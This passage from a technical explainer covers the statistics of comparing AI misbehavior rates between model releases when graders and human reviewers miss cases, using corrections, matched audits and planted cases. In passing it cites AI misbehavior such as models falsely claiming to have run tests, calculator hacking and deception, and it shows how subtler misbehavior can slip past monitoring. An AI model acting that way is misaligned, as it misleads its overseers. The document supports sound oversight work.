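| PPI++, separate | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
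| PPI++, separate, twice the labels | 80.6% | 66.5% | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

Gemma was the more accurate model, but it was well behind Qwen on the raw labels, and the shared correction more than doubled that deficit. The difference between the two corrected rates is the raw difference divided by Qwen's J, and −12.7 ÷ 0.38 is about −33. Dividing by J is correct when grader error has shrunk a real difference, but here grader error had created the difference that the correction enlarged.

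Calibrating separately removed the false lead, but Gemma's corrected accuracy could then be anything from 0% to 100%. The interval for the difference was more than 100 points wide, too wide to help choose between the models.

PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about three times the true figure, which both intervals exclude. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the interval but barely changed the estimate. Fiedler does not explain the overestimate. Estimates from random calibration sets should be right on average over many splits, but Fiedler used only one, so the calibration questions may have happened to suit Gemma. Even so, the error is larger than would usually be expected with intervals this narrow.

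A different grader, Google's Gemma 4 31B, produced the same pattern, with a raw difference of −11.5 points and a shared correction of −21.8. It accepted 97.5% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of those from Gemma 3, a model in its own family. Mistral Large had accepted the same share of Gemma 3's correct answers. This suggests that something about how Gemma 3 wrote up its reasoning led both graders to reject correct answers, and that a developer could not have solved the problem by switching to an unrelated grader.

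### False differences that the diagnostics miss

In biology, a developer who measured J for each model would have had ample warning, because J differed by 0.29 and the confidence interval for the difference was far from zero. On the mathematics questions, the diagnostics looked acceptable, but the raw labels gave Qwen a false lead of 4.6 points, and the shared correction increased it to 8.9 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 15.6.

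With Gemma 4 31B as the grader, J was similar for the two models (0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.67 for Qwen), yet the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The grader's sensitivity was about four points lower on Gemma 3 than on Qwen, and its specificity was about one point higher. These differences partly cancel in J but add up in Fiedler's bias formula, because both make Gemma 3 look less accurate. A developer should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

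PPI++ performed well on the mathematics questions. Its estimates were all within about 1.2 points of the true difference, and the intervals included zero.

Raw labels can also get the difference between two models right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large's labels gave Gemma a lead of 2.5 points, almost exactly the true 2.6. But they put the two models' accuracy at 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. The lead was accurate only because Mistral Large overrated both models by about the same amount, nearly 40 points. Its errors may not cancel when it grades another model.

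Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model before deciding whether to share a calibration set, but acknowledges that this uses much of the labeling budget that sharing was meant to save. Once the grader is shown to be stable across a set of models, later evaluations of those models can share a calibration set. This helps little when a developer is comparing releases, because each new release is a model the grader hasn't been tested on.

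### Testing whether an old calibration still holds

A compromise is to keep the old calibration but check it against a small labeled sample from each new model. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) did this with 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. It calibrated a grader's scores on one version of a system, then tested whether the calibrated scores were right on average for four others. If a version fails the test, the developer has to recalibrate or not report an absolute score for it.

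The calibration held for three fairly ordinary variants, such as a version with a different prompt. It failed for a version designed to be unhelpful, whose calibrated scores were 0.31 too high on average. The test can therefore detect a large failure. A new release is more like the ordinary variants, so any shift in reviewer error is likely to be much smaller.

Detecting small shifts takes many labels when misbehavior is rare. In the example where sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%, false alarms minus misses go from +9 to −51 per 10,000 conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, the developer would need reference labels for about 3,200 random conversations from the new release, even if it knew the old error rates exactly. With 200 labels, it would probably not detect the change and would report the false decline.

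Developers can adjust for a grader's errors if they know what causes them. Landesberg and Narayan's calibration can account for response length, since graders often reward long answers. *Skewed Score* (2025) presents a statistical model for estimating how much a grader favors longer answers or its own, though the paper demonstrates it only on simulated data. Such adjustments help when a new release differs from the old one in ways the developer thought to measure, so they would not have helped with a new behavior like calculator hacking.

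### Labeling both sides of the comparison

Researchers can measure a difference directly instead of correcting it. In a matched audit, the two models respond to the same prompts and expert reviewers label both sets of responses. Crayton used the same method to compare prompts instead of models.

The scorer's false-positive rates ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across kinds of prompt, but the samples were too small to rule out equal rates. The audit had between 20 and 38 acceptable responses for each kind of prompt, and it would have needed about 292 to detect even a 10-point difference.

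Crayton also selected 50 questions about nonexistent things for each of six models. Each model continued from its own earlier answer to each question under four different prompts, which produced 1,200 responses. Two language models, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M3, independently labeled all the responses without seeing the scorer's labels.

| Change in unsupported claims, in points | Scorer | Main rater (95% interval) | Second rater |
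|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing certainty vs. neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to +7.8) | +2.3 |
| Insisting the thing exists vs. neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (+2.1 to +11.8) | +10.7 |
| Insisting it exists vs. telling the model to assume so | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 |

The scorer was badly off on one comparison, somewhat off on another and almost exactly right on the third. Crayton could not have worked out from an overall accuracy figure how far off the scorer was on each comparison.

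Crayton also tried separate Rogan-Gladen corrections for the prompt insisting that the thing exists and the neutral prompt. The specificity estimates, 82.1% and 96.0%, were based on 28 and 25 acceptable responses. The corrected difference between the prompts was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, so the direction of the difference was uncertain. Labeling the matched responses directly gave an interval about a third as wide.

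The source of the calibration cases also mattered. On Crayton's separate sample of 550 responses, chosen to include many difficult ones, the scorer's F1 was 0.669, compared with 0.916 on the smaller balanced sample. For the neutral prompt, its precision was 67% on the difficult sample and 96% on the balanced one. A developer can use a collection of difficult conversations to find reviewers' weaknesses, but should not use the error rates measured on it to correct results from ordinary traffic.

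The matched audit took 2,400 ratings (300 pairings, four prompts and two raters). In these tests, unsupported claims appeared in around 40% or more of responses to the neutral prompt. If a misbehavior rate fell from 3% to 2%, 300 pairs would contain about nine bad responses from the old release and six from the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, the developer would need about 3,800 pairs, or about 15,000 ratings with two raters, if the two releases fail on unrelated prompts. If the new release fails only where the old one did, about 800 pairs would be enough.

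Matching is also difficult in long conversations, because what the user writes next depends on the model's last reply. A developer could have each release write only the next response in a real conversation, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI. The audit would then miss misbehavior that develops over several turns.

### Errors in the reference labels

Both corrections and matched audits treat the reference labels as correct. Fiedler had an answer key, but nobody has one for deception. Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-5 as their reference, and neither of Crayton's raters was human.

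Crayton's raters disagreed on only 57 of the 1,200 responses (4.75%), yet changing seven of the main rater's labels would erase the 2.3-point difference, and changing 21 would erase the 7-point one. If the main rater's rate for each prompt could be off by five points, only the largest of the three differences would be sure to keep its direction. When two language models agree, they may be making the same mistake. Crayton acknowledges that human labels would be needed to show whether the main rater judges better than the scorer or only differently.

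Human labels can have the same weakness if the labelers see the grader's verdict first. The recommender study's labeling form displayed the verdict, which pulls people toward agreeing with it, according to the paper. Reference reviewers should label without seeing the grader's verdict.

Even then, the reference reviewers and the ordinary ones may miss the same cases. Suppose a new release misbehaves in 200 of 10,000 conversations, obviously in 100 and subtly in the other 100. Ordinary reviewers catch 90 of the obvious cases and 10 of the subtle ones, so their sensitivity is 50%. The reference reviewers catch all the obvious cases but only 20 of the subtle ones, including the 10 that ordinary reviewers caught. Measured against those 120 cases, the ordinary reviewers' sensitivity appears to be 83%. Leaving false alarms aside, the developer would correct the apparent rate from 1% to 1.2%, when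 the true rate is 2%. A larger calibration set labeled in the same way would only narrow the interval around 1.2%.

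## A worked comparison of two releases using both controls

Relabeling and calibration correct different errors. The difference is easiest to see when the true rates are known, which they never are in real comparisons, so this section uses two invented releases.

The old release misbehaves in 2.0% of conversations and the new one in 2.5%, so the new model misbehaves 25% more often. The developer samples 10,000 conversations from each. Between the releases, it hires a new team of reviewers and rewrites the rubric in clearer language, without changing what counts as misbehavior.

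The old team had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%. The new team, using the new rubric, has a specificity of 99.8%. It catches 70% of the old release's misbehavior but only 50% of the new release's, which is subtler.

| Comparison | Old release | New release | Change | Error that the step removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each release labeled by its own team | 2.09% | 1.445% | −31% | None |
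| New team relabels the old sample | 1.596% | 1.445% | −9% | Differences between the teams and rubrics on old material |
| Both corrected, calibration from old outputs | 2.00% | 1.78% | −11% | False alarms, and cases missed at the old rate |
| Both corrected, separate calibration | 2.00% | 2.50% | +25% | Extra misses on the new release |

In the first row, the old team catches 160 of 200 cases and raises 49 false alarms, while the new team catches 125 of 250 and raises about 20. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in the measured rate is roughly 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, so the developer could report a statistically significant improvement.

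The new team then relabels the old sample without knowing the original labels or which release it is reading. It catches 140 cases and raises about 20 false alarms, for a rate of 1.596%. The remaining fall of 0.15 points has an interval from −0.49 to +0.19, so it could easily be due to chance. A careful developer would withdraw the claim of improvement, but might wrongly conclude that the two models behave about equally well.

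Correcting both rates with the new team's results on old outputs (70% and 99.8%) recovers the old release's true rate exactly. This is not evidence that the new release's 1.78% is right, though it may reassure the developer. The relative fall grows slightly because the correction subtracts the same 0.2 points of false alarms from both rates. Detecting that misbehavior rose requires the 50% figure, which has to come from the new release's own conversations.

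### Where the false decline comes from

The new team's total on the new release is 64.5 labels lower than the old team's total on the old release, and this difference is the sum of four changes.

| Cause | Change in labels per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| The new team raises fewer false alarms | −29.4 |
| The new team catches fewer of the old release's cases | −20.0 |
| The new release's misbehavior is harder to spot | −50.0 |
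| The new release misbehaves more often | +34.9 |
| Total | −64.5 |

Relabeling measures the combined effect of the top two rows, a loss of 49.4 labels unrelated to the models. Without reference labels from the new release, the developer cannot tell whether the remaining loss of 15.1 labels reflects a small real improvement or, as here, a large loss of sensitivity that outweighs a rise in misbehavior.

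The split between the last two causes depends on the order of the calculation. Counting the 50 additional cases at 50% sensitivity instead of 70% would give −40 and +24.9, with the same sum. A developer should therefore avoid statements such as "three-quarters of the decline came from subtler misbehavior."

Separate calibration makes relabeling unnecessary in principle, since correcting the old team's 2.09% with that team's own error rates also gives 2.0%. Relabeling is still worth doing first because it requires no reference labels and, in this example, is enough to prevent a false announcement.

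### How many labels a rare behavior needs

In the last row of the comparison, we assumed that the developer knew the new team's sensitivity exactly. Suppose instead that the developer estimates it by having reference reviewers study 2,000 random conversations from the new release. About 50 of them contain misbehavior, and the team caught 25 of those. With only 50 cases, the 95% margin of error on the sensitivity is about 14 points, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 36% to 64%. The corrected rate for the new release could be between about 2.0% and 3.5%.

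That range accounts only for uncertainty about sensitivity. The variance formula from Lee and colleagues also includes sampling error and uncertainty about specificity, and gives an interval of about 1.6% to 3.4%.

The developer could get a better estimate by using the reference labels alone. Reference reviewers found misbehavior in 50 of 2,000 random conversations, a rate of 2.5% with an interval of 1.8% to 3.2%. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) points out that a random calibration sample estimates the true rate directly. Combining the team's labels with the reference labels through PPI++ narrows the interval to about 1.9% to 3.1%.

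If reference reviewers also study 2,000 old conversations, direct counting puts the change between the releases at +0.5 percentage points, with an interval from −0.4 to +1.4. This is enough to reject the published claim of a 31% fall, which would be −0.62 points from 2.0%, but the interval includes zero, so it doesn't show that the new model is worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.5%, the developer would need nearly 14,000 reference labels from each release.

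Real projects face the same limit. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used language models to scan records of AI agents at work for problems that would invalidate a test, such as an answer left where the agent could find it. They calculated that a usable estimate of a scanner's sensitivity requires about 100 confirmed cases. To find that many, people would have to read about 1,000 records at a prevalence of 10%, or 4,000 at the invented release's 2.5%. With 100 cases, the margin of error on a sensitivity of 50% would still be about 10 points. Reducing it to 5 points would require reading more than 15,000 of the invented release's records.

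### Oversampling suspicious conversations

Reference reviewers can find more misbehavior per hour if they focus on conversations likely to contain it. In the example, they could read all 145 conversations the team flagged and a random 1,855 of the 9,855 it did not flag. They would confirm 125 of the flags and find about 23 or 24 cases the team had missed.

Each missed case stands for about 5.3 in the full sample, because the reference reviewers read only 1,855 of 9,855. Weighting by 5.3 gives about 125 missed cases and the correct sensitivity, 50%. If the developer forgets the weights, it will count 125 caught cases out of 148 or 149 and get a sensitivity of 84%.

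The margin of error falls from about 14 points to 11 for the same amount of reading, a modest gain. Checking the flagged conversations shows how many were false alarms, but the misses are all among the unflagged conversations, where they make up little more than 1%.

A risk score can help to find them. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that the ideal method would draw only the defective items, which is impossible without knowing the labels beforehand, so a score has to stand in for them. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that does this every day at Pinterest. For a set of conversations, where the number of views doesn't matter, their rule reduces to:

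chance of selection ∝ risk scoreᵞ + ε

The exponent γ controls how strongly the sample favors risky items, and the small constant ε ensures that even the safest-looking item can be chosen. Dividing by each item's chance of selection corrects the estimate for this uneven sampling. In production, sampling this way raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times. In a simulation, γ = 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower than ignoring the score. Raising γ to 4 made it 2.9 times wider than at γ = 1, because a few low-scoring items had very large weights.

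Suppose a grader marks 1,000 of the example's unflagged conversations as suspicious, and these include 100 of the 125 missed cases. Reading those 1,000, all the flagged conversations and 855 of the rest would reduce the margin of error to about 9 points. But a grader may have the same trouble with subtle misbehavior as the reviewers. If the suspicious 1,000 include only 25 of the missed cases, the margin is about as wide as with random sampling, and each case found among the 855 adds about ten to the estimated total. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score less accurate in simulations, the estimates stayed right on average, but their intervals widened by up to 63%.

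The number of low-risk items reviewers read therefore matters. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a model to find mentions of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes. To check the model, the researchers sampled heavily from reports it had given probabilities between 0.30 and 0.95, and drew only 25 from below 0.30. That is reasonable if a confident "no" is nearly always right. With a new release, though, the dangerous conversations may be the ones a grader confidently rates as harmless. If reviewers read 25 conversations from that group and found no dangerous ones, the miss rate there could still be up to about 11%.

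Dobi and colleagues also have people check a random part of each day's sample, chosen by the same rule, so that the error rates apply to the same mix of material as the estimate. When the measured rate jumps, the system labels the same items again and experts examine the violations that most influence the rate. This works well for finding false alarms, which they expect to be the main type of error when violations are rare. It would not have exposed the false decline in the example, because rechecking flagged items does not reveal violations that were missed.

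### Planted cases

A developer can avoid searching for rare cases by planting conversations known to contain misbehavior in the reviewers' queue. With 200 planted cases, the margin of error on a sensitivity of 50% is about 7 percentage points, half the margin from 2,000 random conversations. Planted cases measure only sensitivity, so the developer still needs acceptable conversations to measure specificity.

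Planted cases are probably easier to spot than real ones. If the new team catches 70% of planted cases but only 50% of real misbehavior, the corrected rate for the new release is 1.78%, the same wrong answer that calibration from old outputs gives. Mohl and colleagues had too few natural examples to develop their scanners, so they altered tasks and prompts to create violations. They used these violations only during development and excluded them from every reported performance figure, which is the safer use.

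The cases are more realistic if the new release writes them, as GPT-5 did when OpenAI gave it questions with the images removed. The wording is then the new model's own, and the correct label is known. But a model's false claims about a missing image may be easier to spot than its false claims about a long coding task, so the measured sensitivity might still be too high.

Planting can also change how reviewers work, because it changes what they see. Serious misbehavior may be about as rare as the targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the prevalence of those targets well below 1%. People miss more targets when targets are rare, as in the baggage check described earlier. In a similar task that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites, the miss rate rose fourfold.

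Adding many planted cases could also have the opposite effect, making reviewers catch more misbehavior than they would in an ordinary queue. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. The effect is not guaranteed, since planted targets in the breast-screening study did no better than double screening.

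Adding 200 planted cases of misbehavior to a queue of 10,000 conversations from the new release raises the share with misbehavior from 2.5% to 4.4%, which reviewers may not notice. Adding the same number to a queue of 1,000 raises it to 19%. The developer should spread planted cases evenly through both releases, give no feedback on them during the comparison, and exclude them when calculating the apparent rates.

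### Where reference labels can come from

Every method except planting depends on someone recognizing misbehavior that ordinary reviewers miss. The obvious approach is to have an expert spend an hour on a conversation instead of a few minutes. Mohl and colleagues gave their human graders unlimited context, web search and help from language models, and the graders discussed ambiguous cases. The researchers still warn that the graders may have missed some misbehavior, especially in long records with hard-to-read code.

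For the final test, those graders could also see the scanners' reports. This probably helped them find problems they would have overlooked, but it may also have biased them toward the scanners' verdicts, which is the same weakness as in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*. A developer can get some of the benefit without the bias by having experts record one label before they see anyone else's and a second label afterward.

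Tool logs provide evidence that doesn't depend on how convincing a model sounds. If a model claims that it ran a test and the log contains no test, the claim is false. Logs are much less useful for detecting flattery, manipulation or a misleading account of the model's reasoning, because these may not involve tools.

Checks against outside facts can expose invented sources and wrong figures. They can't distinguish deception from an honest mistake, so the rubric has to specify whether both count. They can also produce false positives. If a fact check wrongly flags 1% of the new release's acceptable conversations, it adds 97 or 98 false cases to the 250 real ones, raising the reference rate to about 3.5%.

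Reference methods may also miss the same cases as the reviewers, which makes the reviewers look more accurate than they are. In a numerical example, *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* compares a test that detects 80% of infections with a reference test that detects half of them and never gives a false positive. If the tests' errors are independent, the comparison still gives the correct 80%. If their results among infected people have a correlation of 0.4, the first test appears to detect 96%.

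The same correlation would make the invented comparison badly misleading. If the reference process found all of the old release's misbehavior but only half of the new release's, then with a correlation of 0.4 the new team's sensitivity on the new release would appear to be 70%, the same as on the old one. The developer would conclude that the team was performing just as well. Counting the reference labels directly would be worse, because misbehavior would seem to fall from 2.0% to 1.25%, a false decline of 38%, which is larger than the one the developer started with.

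Statistical adjustments help little here. In simulations for *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, every correction method performed poorly when the errors of the test and the reference were correlated. A better approach is to use reference methods that fail for different reasons and compare their results.

If log checks find 100 cases in the new release, a longer review finds 150, and 60 appear in both lists, the estimated total is 100 × 150 ÷ 60, or 250. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The formula assumes that the two methods err independently. If both tend to find the same obvious cases, so that 80 appear in both lists, the estimate drops to about 188, which is still more than the 170 cases the two methods found between them.

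### When no calibration is possible

A developer with no trustworthy labels for the new release can work backward from the published result. It assumes that the true rate did not change and calculates how low sensitivity must have been to produce the new apparent rate:

sensitivity needed = [new apparent rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − old true rate)] ÷ old true rate

If the true rate stayed at 2.0% and specificity at 99.5%, sensitivity would have to drop from 80% to 48% to explain the whole fall in the apparent rate from 2.09% to 1.445%. If specificity had risen to 99.8%, as it did in the example, a drop to 62% would be enough. A developer who doesn't know the specificity on the new release should report the required sensitivity for several plausible values of specificity.

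When the old error rates are also unknown, a rougher version of the calculation needs only the two apparent rates. If precision is the same on both releases and the true rate did not change, sensitivity must have fallen by the same percentage as the apparent rate, which is 31% here. The 37% figure for GPT-5 came from the same reasoning. The evaluators in Wen's experiment lost between 26% and 44% of their sensitivity, so a 31% loss is plausible and the published decline deserves little confidence.

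After relabeling, a smaller drop in reviewer sensitivity would be enough to erase the difference between the releases. The new team measured 1.596% on the old sample, where its sensitivity was 70%. A drop to 62% on the new release, or only 15 more missed cases per 10,000 conversations, would erase the remaining difference. Crayton's count of the label changes needed to erase a result also shows how fragile that result is.

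Readers can use the threshold to see what they must believe to accept the reported improvement, but it is not an estimate and cannot show that sensitivity fell to 62%.

### What to publish

Fiedler and Crayton both provide checklists for reporting comparisons made with graders, and most of their advice applies equally to human reviewers. Fiedler recommends weakening the claim when the error rates look unstable, instead of choosing whichever correction gives the best result. Crayton recommends deciding how much reviewer error to tolerate before seeing the results, and withholding a comparison if the audit is inconclusive.

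A published comparison of two releases should state:

- the rubric used for each release, and both releases' rates under the same version if it changed
- who labeled each release and when, and whether they knew which one they were reading
- the number of conversations and the apparent rate for each release, before any correction
- the old sample's rate according to its original reviewers and according to the current ones
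- sensitivity and specificity on each release separately, with the number of reference cases behind each figure and how the developer chose or created them
- how the reference reviewers reached their labels, and what kinds of misbehavior they would probably miss
- a confidence interval for the difference that includes the uncertainty from calibration
- how far sensitivity on the new release would have to fall to erase the reported change
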